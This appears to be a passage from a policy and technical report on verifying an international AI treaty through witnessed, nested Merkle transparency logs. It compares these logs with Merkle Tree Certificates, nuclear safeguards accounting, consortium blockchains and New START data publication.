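A must also send the text of the two lower heads, because each entry is a whole head, with its name, size, root and signature. The reader checks that each head contains the root just calculated. If the last line matches the international root the reader already holds, d3 is in the laboratory's log.

The proof stays small for logs of realistic size. Suppose the national and international logs start afresh every month:

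| Log | Entries | Hashes in the proof | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Up to about a billion records | 30 | 960 |
| National | 30 laboratories × 31 days = 930 heads | 10 | 320 |
| International | 8 countries × 31 days = 248 heads | 8 | 256 |
| Total | | 48 | 1,536 |

With the two lower heads, the whole proof is under two kilobytes.

If A sends the hash of d3 instead of the record itself, the reader can still confirm which laboratory logged d3, at what position and under which day's head. An inspector inside the laboratory can later compare the record with the hash. The reader also learns from the two lower heads how many records the laboratory has logged and how many heads the national log contains, but nothing about the other laboratories' records.

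However, these inclusion proofs do not show that the laboratory only added to its log. If the laboratory rewrote Monday's records on Tuesday, both days' heads could still be in the national log with valid inclusion proofs. The national log would preserve the evidence of the rewrite, but to detect it, someone would still have to ask the laboratory for a consistency proof between the two heads.

### What a national log can hide

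A's technology ministry would probably run the national log, and everything the outside world received from A's laboratories would then pass through it.

The ministry could leave a laboratory's head out of the national log. If 30 laboratories must each submit one head a day, the log should grow by 30 entries a day, so readers abroad would notice if it grew by 29. But the ministry could fill the gap with a worthless entry. An outsider would have to read the 30 entries and check that each laboratory had signed one to catch this.

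The ministry could also hold a head back. If Tuesday's head does not leave the country until Friday, the laboratory and the ministry have three days to rewrite it together. Some delays are innocent and come from the signing schedule. If all three logs sign at noon each day and each just misses the head from the log below, an event on Monday afternoon reaches the international log on Thursday. If the national log instead signs at 13:00 and the international log at 14:00, the event arrives on Tuesday.

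A fork, in which a laboratory signs two different versions of its log, is harder to notice. Suppose the laboratory shows one version to B's visiting inspectors and gives the other to the ministry. The national log then contains only the head of the ministry's version, and every proof from it is valid. B will find the fork only if its inspectors take home the head they were shown and ask for proof that the national log includes it.

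Each laboratory should send its log head directly to foreign witnesses as well as to the ministry, because even an honest laboratory is unlikely to report its own government for dropping or delaying the head. The ministry could still order a laboratory to stop sending it to them, but the witnesses would notice the missing head the same day.

### Witnesses at the top or at every level

Using the earlier quorum of three witnesses out of four, the eight countries would need the following:

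| Logs with witnesses | Heads a day | Cosignatures needed a day | Cosignatures a reader checks for one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| International only | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| International and national | 9 | 27 | 6 |
| All three levels | 249 | 747 | 9 |

Witnesses for the international log prevent only forks of that log. They would cosign it even if the head of A's national log on Tuesday contradicted Monday's, because new entries would only have been added to the international log. Witnesses for the national logs would refuse Tuesday's head, but they would not notice a laboratory rewriting its own log. Only witnesses that receive the laboratories' heads and consistency proofs can prevent a laboratory from doing so.

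Cost is a poor reason to stop at the top. Even with ML-DSA, 747 signatures a day come to only 1.8 megabytes.

Secrecy is a better reason, because a witness for a laboratory's log learns that the laboratory exists and how many records it adds each day. A could replace the laboratories' names with code numbers, and the laboratories could add dummy entries to hide the true number of records. If A refuses even that, the parties could at least have witnesses for the national logs and let inspectors demand consistency proofs from a few randomly chosen laboratories.

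### Merkle Tree Certificates

Chrome is preparing to bring Merkle Tree Certificates to the web, a design in which the party being checked runs the log and outsiders cosign it. In Certificate Transparency (CT), a certificate authority signs a certificate and then submits it to logs. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. The authority adds an entry to its own log and then signs the log's new state, thereby vouching for every entry so far. Once outsiders have cosigned, the website receives a certificate containing an inclusion proof and the cosignatures, so browsers no longer rely on a log operator's promise to publish.

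The main reason for the new design is to reduce the data sent in each connection. With ML-DSA, the authority's signature and two logs' promises would add 7,260 bytes. Under the new design, a browser can download some of a log's hashes in advance and then accept a certificate with no signatures. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the proof would take 23 hashes, or 736 bytes, for a large authority that issues 4.4 million certificates an hour. The design also saves monitors work, because each certificate is in a single log. CT logs overlap, so a monitor has to download many certificates several times.

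An authority that runs its own log could fork it or withhold entries, just as a monitored state could. The draft therefore recommends that browsers require a quorum of outside cosigners, but leaves the numbers to the browser makers.

Some of the draft's other rules would suit a treaty:

- An authority that signs two conflicting versions is responsible for the entries in both. Under this rule, A could not excuse the northern training run by pointing to the version that lists only the southern one. It would have to answer for two runs when the treaty allows one.
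- If an authority withholds entries, browsers can reject them by their position in the log without knowing what they contain. Treaty parties could likewise treat entries 4,000 to 4,200 as undeclared activity until A produced them.
- An authority may add to only one of its numbered logs at a time, and browsers should reject numbers above a set limit. Otherwise it could hide an entry in log 900, where no monitor would think to look.

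In Merkle Tree Certificates, no higher log collects the authorities' heads, so the logs are not nested. The closest equivalent to a higher log is the service that sends hashes to browsers in advance. It can check the cosignatures for the browser, which puts the browser maker in the same position as A's ministry. A dishonest maker could send one user a hash from a false version of a log. Users already have to trust the maker because they run its browser, but B has no similar reason to trust A's ministry.

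The design is not yet a finished standard. The IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)* page lists version 08, dated 1 November 2026, as a working group document. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) announced that Chrome would accept applications for test cosigners from July. The public start is planned for early 2027, and Google intends to open a separate list of accepted authorities for these certificates only in the third quarter of that year.

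Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue Merkle Tree Certificates by the end of March but still needs Chrome's approval (GeekRadar, *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next*, 2026). Let's Encrypt has a contract worth more than €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency to develop its own authority for these certificates through 2027 (Let's Encrypt, 2026). Apple has adopted rules on three cosignatures and seven-day validity (Ivezic, *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*, 2026). Evidence of how well outsiders police an authority's own log on the public web will therefore start to arrive only next year.

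### Nuclear accounts in layers

Nuclear safeguards have used layered reporting for about half a century, without cryptographic proofs. A plant operator keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium and reports changes to a national authority, which runs the state system of accounting and control. The state then reports to the IAEA. Under the standard safeguards agreement, it must report changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. The report of a change on 1 March is therefore due by 30 April, and a treaty log on the same timetable would give a state up to 60 days to rewrite an entry.

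The IAEA uses the state's accounts but has to verify them independently. Its inspectors compare the plant's books with the state's reports, then count, weigh and measure the material. The agency also compares one state's reported exports with another's reported imports. This comparison cannot detect a shipment that neither state reports. Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China in 1991, and the IAEA did not confirm this until 2003.

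Under the Euratom treaty, nuclear plant operators in the European Union report directly to the European Commission and tell their own governments what they have sent. The Commission has its own inspectors and forwards accounts to the IAEA. A government that wanted to suppress a plant's report would have to get the plant to falsify it or persuade the Commission to cooperate. An AI agreement could copy this arrangement by having laboratories send their log heads directly to a regional or joint log, with a copy to the national ministry.

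Argentina and Brazil, long-standing nuclear rivals, kept their national authorities when they created a joint agency, ABACC, in 1991. The national authorities send their accounts to ABACC, which passes them to the IAEA. ABACC uses inspectors from each country to check the other's plants. ABACC and the IAEA coordinate their work, but each has to reach its own conclusions.

ABACC is the more relevant precedent for the United States and China, since neither would let a supranational body like the Commission collect records directly from its companies. But it is only partly encouraging, because Argentina and Brazil had returned to civilian rule and begun opening nuclear sites to each other before they founded the agency.

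### When the layers disagree

Inspectors should check nested logs in both directions. To check upward, they pick a job they know ran in a laboratory and ask for its path to the international head. This catches records that the laboratory or the ministry left out. To check downward, they pick a random entry in the national log and ask the laboratory for the matching head and some of the records under it. This catches invented heads and lost records.

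The signatures help to show where a conflict arose:

| What inspectors find | Who is probably responsible |
|---|---|
| Two conflicting heads with the laboratory's signature | The laboratory, or a thief with its key |
| Two conflicting heads with the ministry's signature | The ministry, or a thief with its key |
| A laboratory head that the national log lacks | The ministry, or a laboratory that never sent it |
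| A national head that the international log lacks | The international log's operator, or a ministry that never sent it |

To settle the last two cases, each log should return an inclusion proof under a signed head for every submission. A laboratory that has this proof can show that it sent its head. If it has none, it should have complained at the time. B does not need to know whether the laboratory or the ministry was at fault, as long as the agreement makes A responsible for both.

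Inspectors should trust different layers for different questions. The highest head with a quorum of outside cosignatures is the best evidence of when a record existed and whether anyone has changed it since. To find out whether the record is true, inspectors have to go to the laboratory, as nuclear inspectors go to the plant, and compare the record with the machines.

Nuclear inspectors can still weigh uranium after somebody has falsified the books. AI inspectors have less to check after a training run, because the laboratory can copy or delete the model file and the chips are already in use for other work. They would therefore have to catch many false entries during the run, or compare them later with measurements from taps on the cables.

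## Consortium blockchains compared with witnessed logs

The parties to a treaty could also all write to one shared ledger instead of keeping national logs. In a consortium blockchain, a fixed group of known members maintains a list of records together, and each member keeps a full copy. They add records in batches called blocks, each of which contains the hash of the previous block. *Exploring Distributed Ledger Technology for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation* (Persi Paoli and Vestergaard, 2021) contrasts such "permissioned" ledgers with open ones like Bitcoin's, which anyone can join.

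The members have to agree on more than a log's witnesses do, because they also put everyone's records into a single order.

### How the members agree on a block

The rules for reaching this agreement form a consensus protocol. A Byzantine-fault-tolerant protocol still works when some members lie or fall silent. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, designed one that later ledgers have adapted. Suppose the members are A, B, an international agency and a neutral state, the agency is the current leader, and the next block is number 58:

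1. A sends its entry to the agency.
2. The agency puts the entry in a block, numbers it 58, and sends it to the other three members.
3. Each of them checks that it has not already accepted a different block 58, then tells everyone that it accepts this one.
4. A member that has the agency's proposal and two matching acceptances tells everyone that it is ready to commit.
5. A member that counts three such messages, including its own, adds the block to its copy.

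Step 3 stops a dishonest leader from getting two different blocks accepted as block 58. The last two steps matter if the leader fails halfway and the members replace it. By then, enough members know about the accepted block to stop the new leader from giving its number to a different block.

Four members are the fewest that can tolerate a dishonest one. Say that f of the n members are dishonest. They may never reply, so the others must be able to act on n − f replies. But the missing replies might belong to honest members with slow connections, in which case all f dishonest members are among those who answered. The honest replies must still outnumber theirs:

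```
(n − f) − f  >  f
n            >  3f
```

The ledger therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members, the same minimum that the quorum rule sets for witnesses when a dishonest witness might sign everything or nothing.

Honest members never commit different blocks under the same number, however slow the network is. But they can commit new blocks only if message delays don't keep growing. A state that cut the other members' connections could therefore stop the ledger but not corrupt it.

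### Ledgers for nuclear and chemical accounts

In March 2020, Finland's nuclear regulator launched a prototype ledger called SLAFKA with the University of New South Wales and the Stimson Center, an American think tank. Inspectors cannot check spent fuel once Finland has buried it more than 400 meters underground, so the regulator wanted records that would stay reliable over the repository's planned 100 years of operation.

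SLAFKA has six fictional members: two power companies, the repository operator, and national, regional and worldwide regulators. The power companies and the repository operator record each batch of nuclear material, with its location, container and the weight of each element, and add an entry whenever they ship, receive, remeasure or bury it. They can see only their own batches, while the regulators can see all of them. The worldwide regulator can't see a batch's exact location within a plant.

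The prototype handled the reports that nuclear safeguards require, according to the Stimson Center. A plant that receives a shipment has to accept the sender's description and record any difference as a separate measurement, so the two plants' accounts of the shipment always match. Regulators would see changes as operators entered them, instead of 30 to 60 days later.

The developers did not try to make SLAFKA secure. Its software, Hyperledger Fabric, can require several members to approve an entry, but the developers left this feature out because nobody had worked out the approval rules. Each member's computer approves its own entries, so in theory a member could approve an invalid one. All the operators are in one country, and the prototype records exported material as belonging to the national regulator. Inspectors would still have to visit the plants, because recording false data on a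 blockchain does not correct it.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, built a ledger for the narrower task of matching reported shipments of nuclear material with reported receipts. Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues (2019) write in *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* that the IAEA's software matches 95 percent of domestic reports but only 25 percent of foreign ones, and staff match the rest by hand. In their prototype, which used simulated reports, states post shipments and receipts, the IAEA confirms the matches, and observers can read parts of the ledger.

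Frazar and colleagues expected faster detection of missing material, scores that would help inspectors choose where to go, and more confidence in the IAEA's conclusions because the agency could not secretly alter its record of the matches. They acknowledge that ordinary workflow software could provide the first two benefits. A witnessed log could provide the third. The prototype could not test agreement between states, because two users on different computers could not work on the same ledger.

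The Stimson Center later turned to trade in chemicals with both industrial and military uses. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare this trade every year, and *MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) reports that three-quarters of the transfers declared for 2023 had discrepancies. The first version of the center's ledger, MATCH, let companies and national authorities in fictional countries record transfers together, using data modeled on real trade (Stimson Center, 2023). The second version has entered live testing (Stimson Center, *MATCH 2.0 Enters Demonstration and Live Testing Phase*).

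*The Trust Machine*, a report by Lyndon Burford of King's College London, proposes a blockchain for checking that states dismantle nuclear warheads. Burford did not build a prototype. According to King's College London's *New report argues blockchain could help reduce nuclear risks* (2020), the ledger would record who had custody of each warhead, collect readings from sensors at remote sites, and let countries without nuclear weapons check the data without seeing it. States could also deposit encrypted declarations and reveal them in stages as relations improved. A witnessed log could also support this staged disclosure if each state logged a hash of its declaration.

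### One writer per log

The strongest reason to prefer separate logs is that each has only one writer. If A alone adds entries to A's log, A decides their order, and the other parties only have to check that A shows everyone the same log. They do not have to agree on whether A's entry came before or after B's.

A result about digital money supports this. Someone with 10 coins might try to pay the same 10 to two shops, much as A might show the northern training run to one country and the southern run to another. Bitcoin prevents this by putting all payments in one order. Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2019), in *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency*, proved that a single order for all payments is unnecessary if each account has a single owner. The owner decides the order of payments from the account, and everyone else checks that there was enough money for each.

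Their system replaces consensus with secure broadcast, which ensures that all honest participants receive the same messages from a given sender in the same order. In an early test with up to 100 participants, it processed 1.5 to 6 times as many payments as a system with consensus. The extra speed would hardly matter for a treaty log with one head a day. The parties would benefit more from leaving out consensus, the hardest part of a blockchain. Guerraoui and colleagues point out that consensus protocols are tricky to implement correctly, and that no fixed procedure can guarantee a decision if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one participant may fail.

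The comparison between payments and training runs holds for any limit that applies to A alone. If A may do only one large run at a time, a reader can check this from A's log without knowing what B did. Witness cosigning is weaker than secure broadcast in one respect, because it does not ensure that a head that reaches one party reaches them all. The parties still need to share the heads they receive.

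A blockchain would also require rivals to run compatible software. Castro and Liskov require every member's computer to produce the same result from the same entries. But they also assume that members fail independently, and recommend that members run different programs and operating systems to help ensure this. The United States and China would have to agree on every change to the ledger's rules and trust that their separate programs implemented it identically. A witness's program can stay the same for years because it only compares heads. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that reliance on blockchains is one reason earlier proposals for comparing heads were not deployed.

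### When the parties need a common order

Separate logs work less well when one state's rights depend on what another has done. Suppose a treaty allows states A and B a combined total of ten large training runs a year, first come, first served, and they have used nine. On the same afternoon, each state logs a tenth run. Neither has forked its log, and the log heads do not show which run came first. A shared ledger would accept one entry and reject the other.

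The shared allowance works like a bank account with two owners. Guerraoui and colleagues proved that such an account needs consensus, but only among its owners. *CryptoConcurrency* (Tonkikh and Kuznetsov, 2022) reduces the need further by letting the owners spend at the same time as long as the balance covers all their payments. Under the treaty, A and B would need to agree on an order only when their claims exceeded what was left. However, two members cannot reach consensus if one is dishonest, so they would need at least two others, such as the agency and a neutral state, to help order the claims. Negotiators could avoid the problem by giving each country five runs of its own.

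Sales and shipments usually need less coordination than a shared allowance. If A ships 1,000 chips to B, only A can remove them from its own inventory, so the order of shipments in A's log is enough. B can log the receipt with the hash of A's entry, which links the two records and shows that the shipment came first. But if A and B jointly own a data center and either can move the chips there, they need a common order for those moves.

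The parties to an agreement make some decisions jointly. If they vote to expel a member on the same day that it votes on something else, they have to know whether its vote still counts. *IA-CCF* (Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues, 2021) describes a consortium ledger that records membership changes alongside ordinary entries, so that a reader can find out which keys were valid at any point. Persi Paoli and Vestergaard warn that the greater danger in permissioned ledgers may be how the controlling authority vets members and manages their access. A treaty could use a small joint ledger for membership, accepted keys and any shared allowance, and keep the records of AI activity in separate logs.

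### Five members, one cheat and one refusal

Suppose five countries, A to E, must choose between the two designs. A wants to show C the northern run and D the southern one. B has quarreled with the others and refuses to vote, cosign or log anything.

A five-member consortium blockchain can tolerate only one dishonest or silent member, and each block needs four signatures. With witnessed logs, each of the five countries has its own log, the other four witness it, and each log head needs three cosignatures.

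Neither design lets A create a fork by getting both versions accepted. In the blockchain, A can sign both conflicting blocks, but C, D and E can each sign only one. That makes five signatures, and the two blocks would need eight. In its own log, A can collect only three of the six cosignatures that two conflicting versions would need.

Without B, the blockchain needs all four remaining members to sign every block, which gives A a veto. If A stops replying, no member's records enter the ledger, including A's. Requiring only three signatures would not solve this, because if B returned, A could get one block signed by C and E and a conflicting one signed by B and D.

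With separate logs, C, D and E can still cosign A's heads without B, so A cannot blame B if A's log stops. But A could block C's log, which has lost B as a witness and needs A, D and E. It could block D's and E's logs in the same way. Adding the agency and a neutral state as witnesses would give each log six witnesses and a quorum of four, so C's log could run without A or B.

The blockchain would also work if the same two newcomers joined, since seven members can tolerate two faults. But as members they would receive the whole ledger, while witnesses receive only heads.

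**Confidentiality.** A consortium blockchain gives every member a copy of the ledger, whereas the witnesses of a log do not need its entries. Castro and Liskov's protocol is not designed to stop a dishonest member from leaking its copy. The countries could encrypt the records or enter only their hashes, but the other members could then no longer check the contents before approving a block. Encrypted copies would also stay in rivals' hands for decades, and someone may eventually break the encryption.

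**Attribution.** The blockchain would probably expose A sooner. If A is the leader and sends C and D different blocks, C and D discover the conflict as soon as they announce what they have accepted. As witnesses to a log, they might not notice until they next compared heads. In either case, A's two signatures are evidence against A. Castro and Liskov's faster version mostly relies on codes made with keys that two members share. These codes prove nothing to an outsider, so a treaty's ledger would have to use signatures throughout.

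If enough members are dishonest to fork the blockchain, most ledgers cannot show who was responsible. Shamis and colleagues solve this by storing the members' signed messages in the ledger and giving users signed receipts. An auditor can use conflicting receipts to identify at least a third of the members as guilty (two in a group of five), even if all of them cheated. But the auditor may need a court or other enforcer to make the members hand over the ledger, and rival states would first have to accept one. The design does not assign blame for a stoppage, so it would not help against B. On a witnessed log, B's missing cosignature is at least visible on every head.

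*Enhancing Accountability and Trust in Distributed Ledgers* (2016) suggests that a consortium could expel a member caught cheating, or make it forfeit a deposit. Expelling a country would be a poor remedy in a treaty, since the other countries joined partly to monitor it.

The blockchain protects better against withheld data. Once A has submitted a full record and the members have committed it, C, D and E all have copies, so A cannot withdraw it. A witnessed log needs mirrors to give the same protection. The blockchain loses this advantage if A submits only hashes.

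## Whether log heads should be public

The parties to a treaty will receive each other's log heads, but they still have to decide whether anyone else may see them. They should decide separately who may see the heads, who may see the entries, and who may see the results of the checks.

Anyone can read the heads and certificates in Certificate Transparency logs, and engineers discuss failures on an open mailing list. Other logs are less open. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026) describes a design for messaging apps in which users can compare heads, but the app shows an entry only to people who need it, such as the owner's contacts. A treaty could likewise make heads public and let only inspectors read the entries.

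Publishing heads would also let anyone see when a numbered head is missing or when two heads conflict. The parties could still keep confidential what inspectors found in the entries.

### What a head gives away

Even if every entry is a hash that nobody can guess, the head still shows how many entries there are, and its publication time shows how fast they are arriving.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is one source of such entries. In an option that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes, each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of its part of a model and logs a short hash of it. Say every working chip in a laboratory logs one hash an hour, and the laboratory publishes hourly heads:

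```
                  size         new entries in the past hour
Tuesday  08:00    8,460,000    20,000
         09:00    8,480,000    20,000
         10:00    8,540,000    60,000
         11:00    8,600,000    60,000
```

Anyone who subtracts each size from the next can see that the laboratory's activity tripled after 09:00. A reader who knows the logging rule can also work out that 40,000 more chips have started work. If the rate drops back after 30 days, the reader can multiply 40,000 chips by 720 hours to get 28.8 million chip-hours of extra work. The heads do not show what the chips were doing, but a sudden increase that ends abruptly after a month looks like a training run. A competitor could learn of a new model months before its release.

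### Hiding the rate

The surest way to hide the rate is to keep it constant. If the site has room for 100,000 chips, the laboratory can log 100,000 entries every hour, using dummy entries for the unused places. Messaging companies similarly want to hide how many users they have and how quickly they gain them. McMillion describes how a company can insert a large batch of fake entries when it starts its log, then add more to keep the growth steady. An outside auditor would see the number, order and approximate timing of the changes, but could not tell which were real. CONIKS, an earlier directory of encryption keys, also uses dummy entries to hide its number of users, according to *TAP* (2022).

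At 32 bytes each, 100,000 entries an hour come to about 28 gigabytes a year, which is little storage. The dummy entries mainly waste inspectors' time. When only 20,000 chips are working, an inspector who picks entries at random has to open about 500 to find 100 genuine ones.

Each dummy should be the hash of the word "dummy" and a secret random number. If the laboratory used 32 random bytes instead, it could later claim that an embarrassing entry was a dummy, and nobody could prove that a record had ever existed. With a hash, it would have to support that claim by revealing a number that, hashed with the word "dummy", matches the entry.

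The constant rate also has to leave room for growth, because if the laboratory installs more chips and raises the rate to 150,000, everyone will notice the expansion. Changing the rate only on 1 January would at least hide the month the chips arrived.

Experience with AI chatbots suggests that adding a random number of dummies would be less effective. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that guesses the topic of an encrypted conversation from the size and timing of the data packets. The paper tested three defenses on services that were hard to protect: padding the packets by random amounts, sending several pieces of text together, and injecting fake packets. Each lowered a measure of the attack's accuracy only from about 98 percent to between 93 and 95 percent. *Whisper Leak* favors fake packets over a constant rate because a constant rate would slow replies. A treaty log can use a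 constant rate because nobody is waiting for it to reply.

The laboratory could also publish heads less often. If it published one each day at noon, Tuesday's head would show 600,000 new entries instead of the usual 480,000, and Wednesday's would show 1,440,000. Readers could still tell that activity had tripled, but not at what hour. A monthly head would hide more, but if the witnesses also had to wait a month, the laboratory could rewrite a month of its log. The witnesses should therefore receive daily heads even if the public doesn't.

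Another method is to have one entry cover many events. *Mandato* (2026), a design for auditing AI agents, periodically puts a batch of records under a single Merkle root. If the laboratory logged one such root an hour, its log would grow by 24 entries a day regardless of what the chips were doing. An inspector could still check any chip's hash, though for a batch of 60,000 the proof would need 16 extra hashes.

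But the log would no longer show how many events took place, and a mirror would hold only the batch's root. If the laboratory lost the list of hashes behind one root, inspectors could not check anything from that hour. The laboratory should therefore give the list to at least one mirror and include the number of events in a part of the record that only inspectors can read.

### The case for publication

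If heads were public, a university, a newspaper or a country outside the treaty could act as a witness. The witness specification, *tlog witness*, does not require a witness to check who sent a head, as long as the log's signature on it is valid. The operator would also have to publish consistency proofs, but these contain only hashes.

Governments might object that they already have their own witnesses and that most public witnesses are still test systems. But volunteer witnesses would not need to count toward the quorum, so an unreliable one could do no harm. Someone without witness software could save each day's head in a text file and compare it with other people's.

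Publication would also make it harder for two governments to conceal a fork together. Suppose B discovers that A has forked its log and agrees to keep quiet in return for a trade concession. If the treaty recognizes only published heads, A has to publish the heads of both versions, and anyone can find the conflict. Without that rule, A could publish the head of one version and show B the other in private. Even with the rule, A and B could agree to ignore false entries, because the public can't read the entries.

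Citizens could use public heads to hold their own government to the treaty. Suppose an engineer in A leaks the record of a forbidden training run, along with the record's secret random number and an inclusion proof. A journalist could check these against the public head, without A's cooperation, and confirm that the record was in A's log by a certain date. If A never logged the run, the heads would not help.

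Keeping heads secret would do little to stop people from verifying leaked records, though a government may want secrecy for that reason. The engineer could leak the head along with the record, and A's signature would show that the head was authentic.

### The case for keeping heads among the parties

Public log heads could reveal military activity, such as a sudden increase in computing at a defense laboratory. States have long guarded comparable details about their weapons. When the START nuclear treaty was negotiated, the Soviet Union insisted on putting the coordinates of missile sites in a separate classified agreement, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group.

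A constant rate of entries would remove most of this danger. A's main rival would receive the heads anyway, so keeping them from the public would protect A mainly against commercial competitors and countries outside the treaty.

Public heads could also lead someone to make a public accusation before anybody understands the fault. Trust Asia took almost three days to explain its forked log. If an outsider posted two conflicting heads from a national log, foreign politicians could demand sanctions that same day, and the accused government might then find it harder to admit an ordinary mistake. The treaty could reduce this risk by stating that a fork is treated as a record-keeping fault until inspectors establish more. Openness can also help the accused, as it did when an outsider's private collection of heads supported Trust Asia's explanation.

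States might also refuse to join a treaty that made their log heads public, and cryptography cannot prevent that. A treaty with confidential heads that both the United States and China had signed would be worth more than a treaty with public heads that neither had signed. Negotiators could compromise by letting each state decide whether to publish its own heads. The New START nuclear treaty had a similar rule.

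### What New START published

The two governments saw far more than the public. They shared a database of the numbers, types and locations of the weapons covered, notified each other of changes, and carried out inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2021). Article VII, in the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), set the rules for publication:

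| Information | Who could publish it |
|---|---|
| Total warheads, launchers, missiles and bombers | Either government, for both countries |
| Other data on a country's own forces | That country |
| Other data received from the other country | Either government, if both agreed |
| Coordinates, site diagrams and the identifiers of individual weapons | Nobody, unless both governments agreed |

Outsiders saw more under START than under New START. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, recalls in *New START Data Exchange* that under START the United States would release, on request, an unclassified version of the detailed memorandum the parties exchanged twice a year. An American official told him in March 2011 that under the new treaty, "all exchanges are classified and will not be subject to release."

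The first joint release of New START data contained only six numbers, three each for the United States and Russia, but outsiders could still check their own estimates against them. Kristensen found in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* that his group's estimates had been off by 4 warheads for the United States and 122 for Russia.

But the totals were not enough to explain changes. By September 2011, Russia had 29 more deployed warheads than in February, although it had five fewer missiles and bombers. That put it 16 warheads above the limit that would apply from 2018. Without a breakdown by missile type, Kristensen's *New START Data* could not identify where the increase had occurred.

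The United States soon began publishing detailed data on its own forces, after former officials and the Federation of American Scientists called for more openness. From the figures for March 2012, Kristensen worked out that one of the eight missile submarines at a base in Washington state carried no missiles and another was only partly loaded. He also pointed out that the treaty's counting rules treated 36 retired bombers stored in Arizona as deployed in North Dakota.

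Publication let an outsider correct a misleading count, but it also revealed how many submarines were out of service, which the United States evidently considered acceptable. Russia did not follow its example, and Kristensen (2018) noted in *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* that there was still no official detailed data on Russian forces. If publishing log heads were optional, outsiders might likewise be able to check only the more open side.

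Confidentiality left the public dependent on the two governments for information when the exchanges stopped, though none of this shows that it weakened the checks between the governments, which had their own inspectors. The Moscow Times (2023) reported that the United States voluntarily announced that it had 1,419 deployed warheads after Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The U.S. State Department (2025) later wrote that it could not provide Russia's totals because Russia no longer supplied the data.

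American officials still published their conclusion that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Outsiders could not examine the intelligence behind it. If an AI treaty made its inspectors' findings public but kept the log heads secret, the public would likewise be unable to check whether the log had been altered.

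### Between public and secret

One compromise is to publish heads after a delay. *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (U.S. State Department, 2002), an annex to START, let the parties release the information in most notifications three months after the notified activity ended. They could not release reports of accidental losses or messages about meetings of the treaty's compliance commission. The country that supplied the information could extend the delay indefinitely for some other notifications, such as those about moving mobile missile launchers.

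A treaty log could publish each head 90 days after its date. The delay would temporarily hide a new training run from competitors, but it would also give A and B time to agree on a cleaned-up log before the public saw anything, if enough of the other witnesses went along with it. The log should not allow extensions, because A could use one to hide one branch of a fork.

The parties could also give heads immediately to a few named neutral witnesses, perhaps two universities and a country outside the treaty. The witnesses would promise to keep the heads confidential, check that entries were only added to the log, and warn every party about a fork. Their promise should lapse if they report a fork and receive no explanation within 60 days. Otherwise, the parties could use it to keep the fork secret.

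A third possibility is to publish only a hash of each head:

```
public value  =  H(random number ‖ date, size and root)
```

A would send B and C the head and the random number, and publish a hash of the two. The hash reveals neither the size of the log nor its root, so it hides the laboratory's activity without dummy entries. B and C can each hash what they received and compare the result with the published hash. If A sent them different heads, at most one would match. B and C must be sure they see the same published hash, so A could print it in several countries' newspapers, as Surety did with its weekly hash.

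The public could not act as witnesses, because they would need the size and root to check a consistency proof. But they could save the value and, when A published the head 90 days later, confirm that A had not replaced it. A and B could then no longer rewrite the log undetected during the delay, although they could still hide a fork they had seen in private.

The hash and the delay work well together for a state that will not pad its log. If a state does pad its log to keep the rate of entries constant, its heads disclose so little that it might as well publish them the same day.
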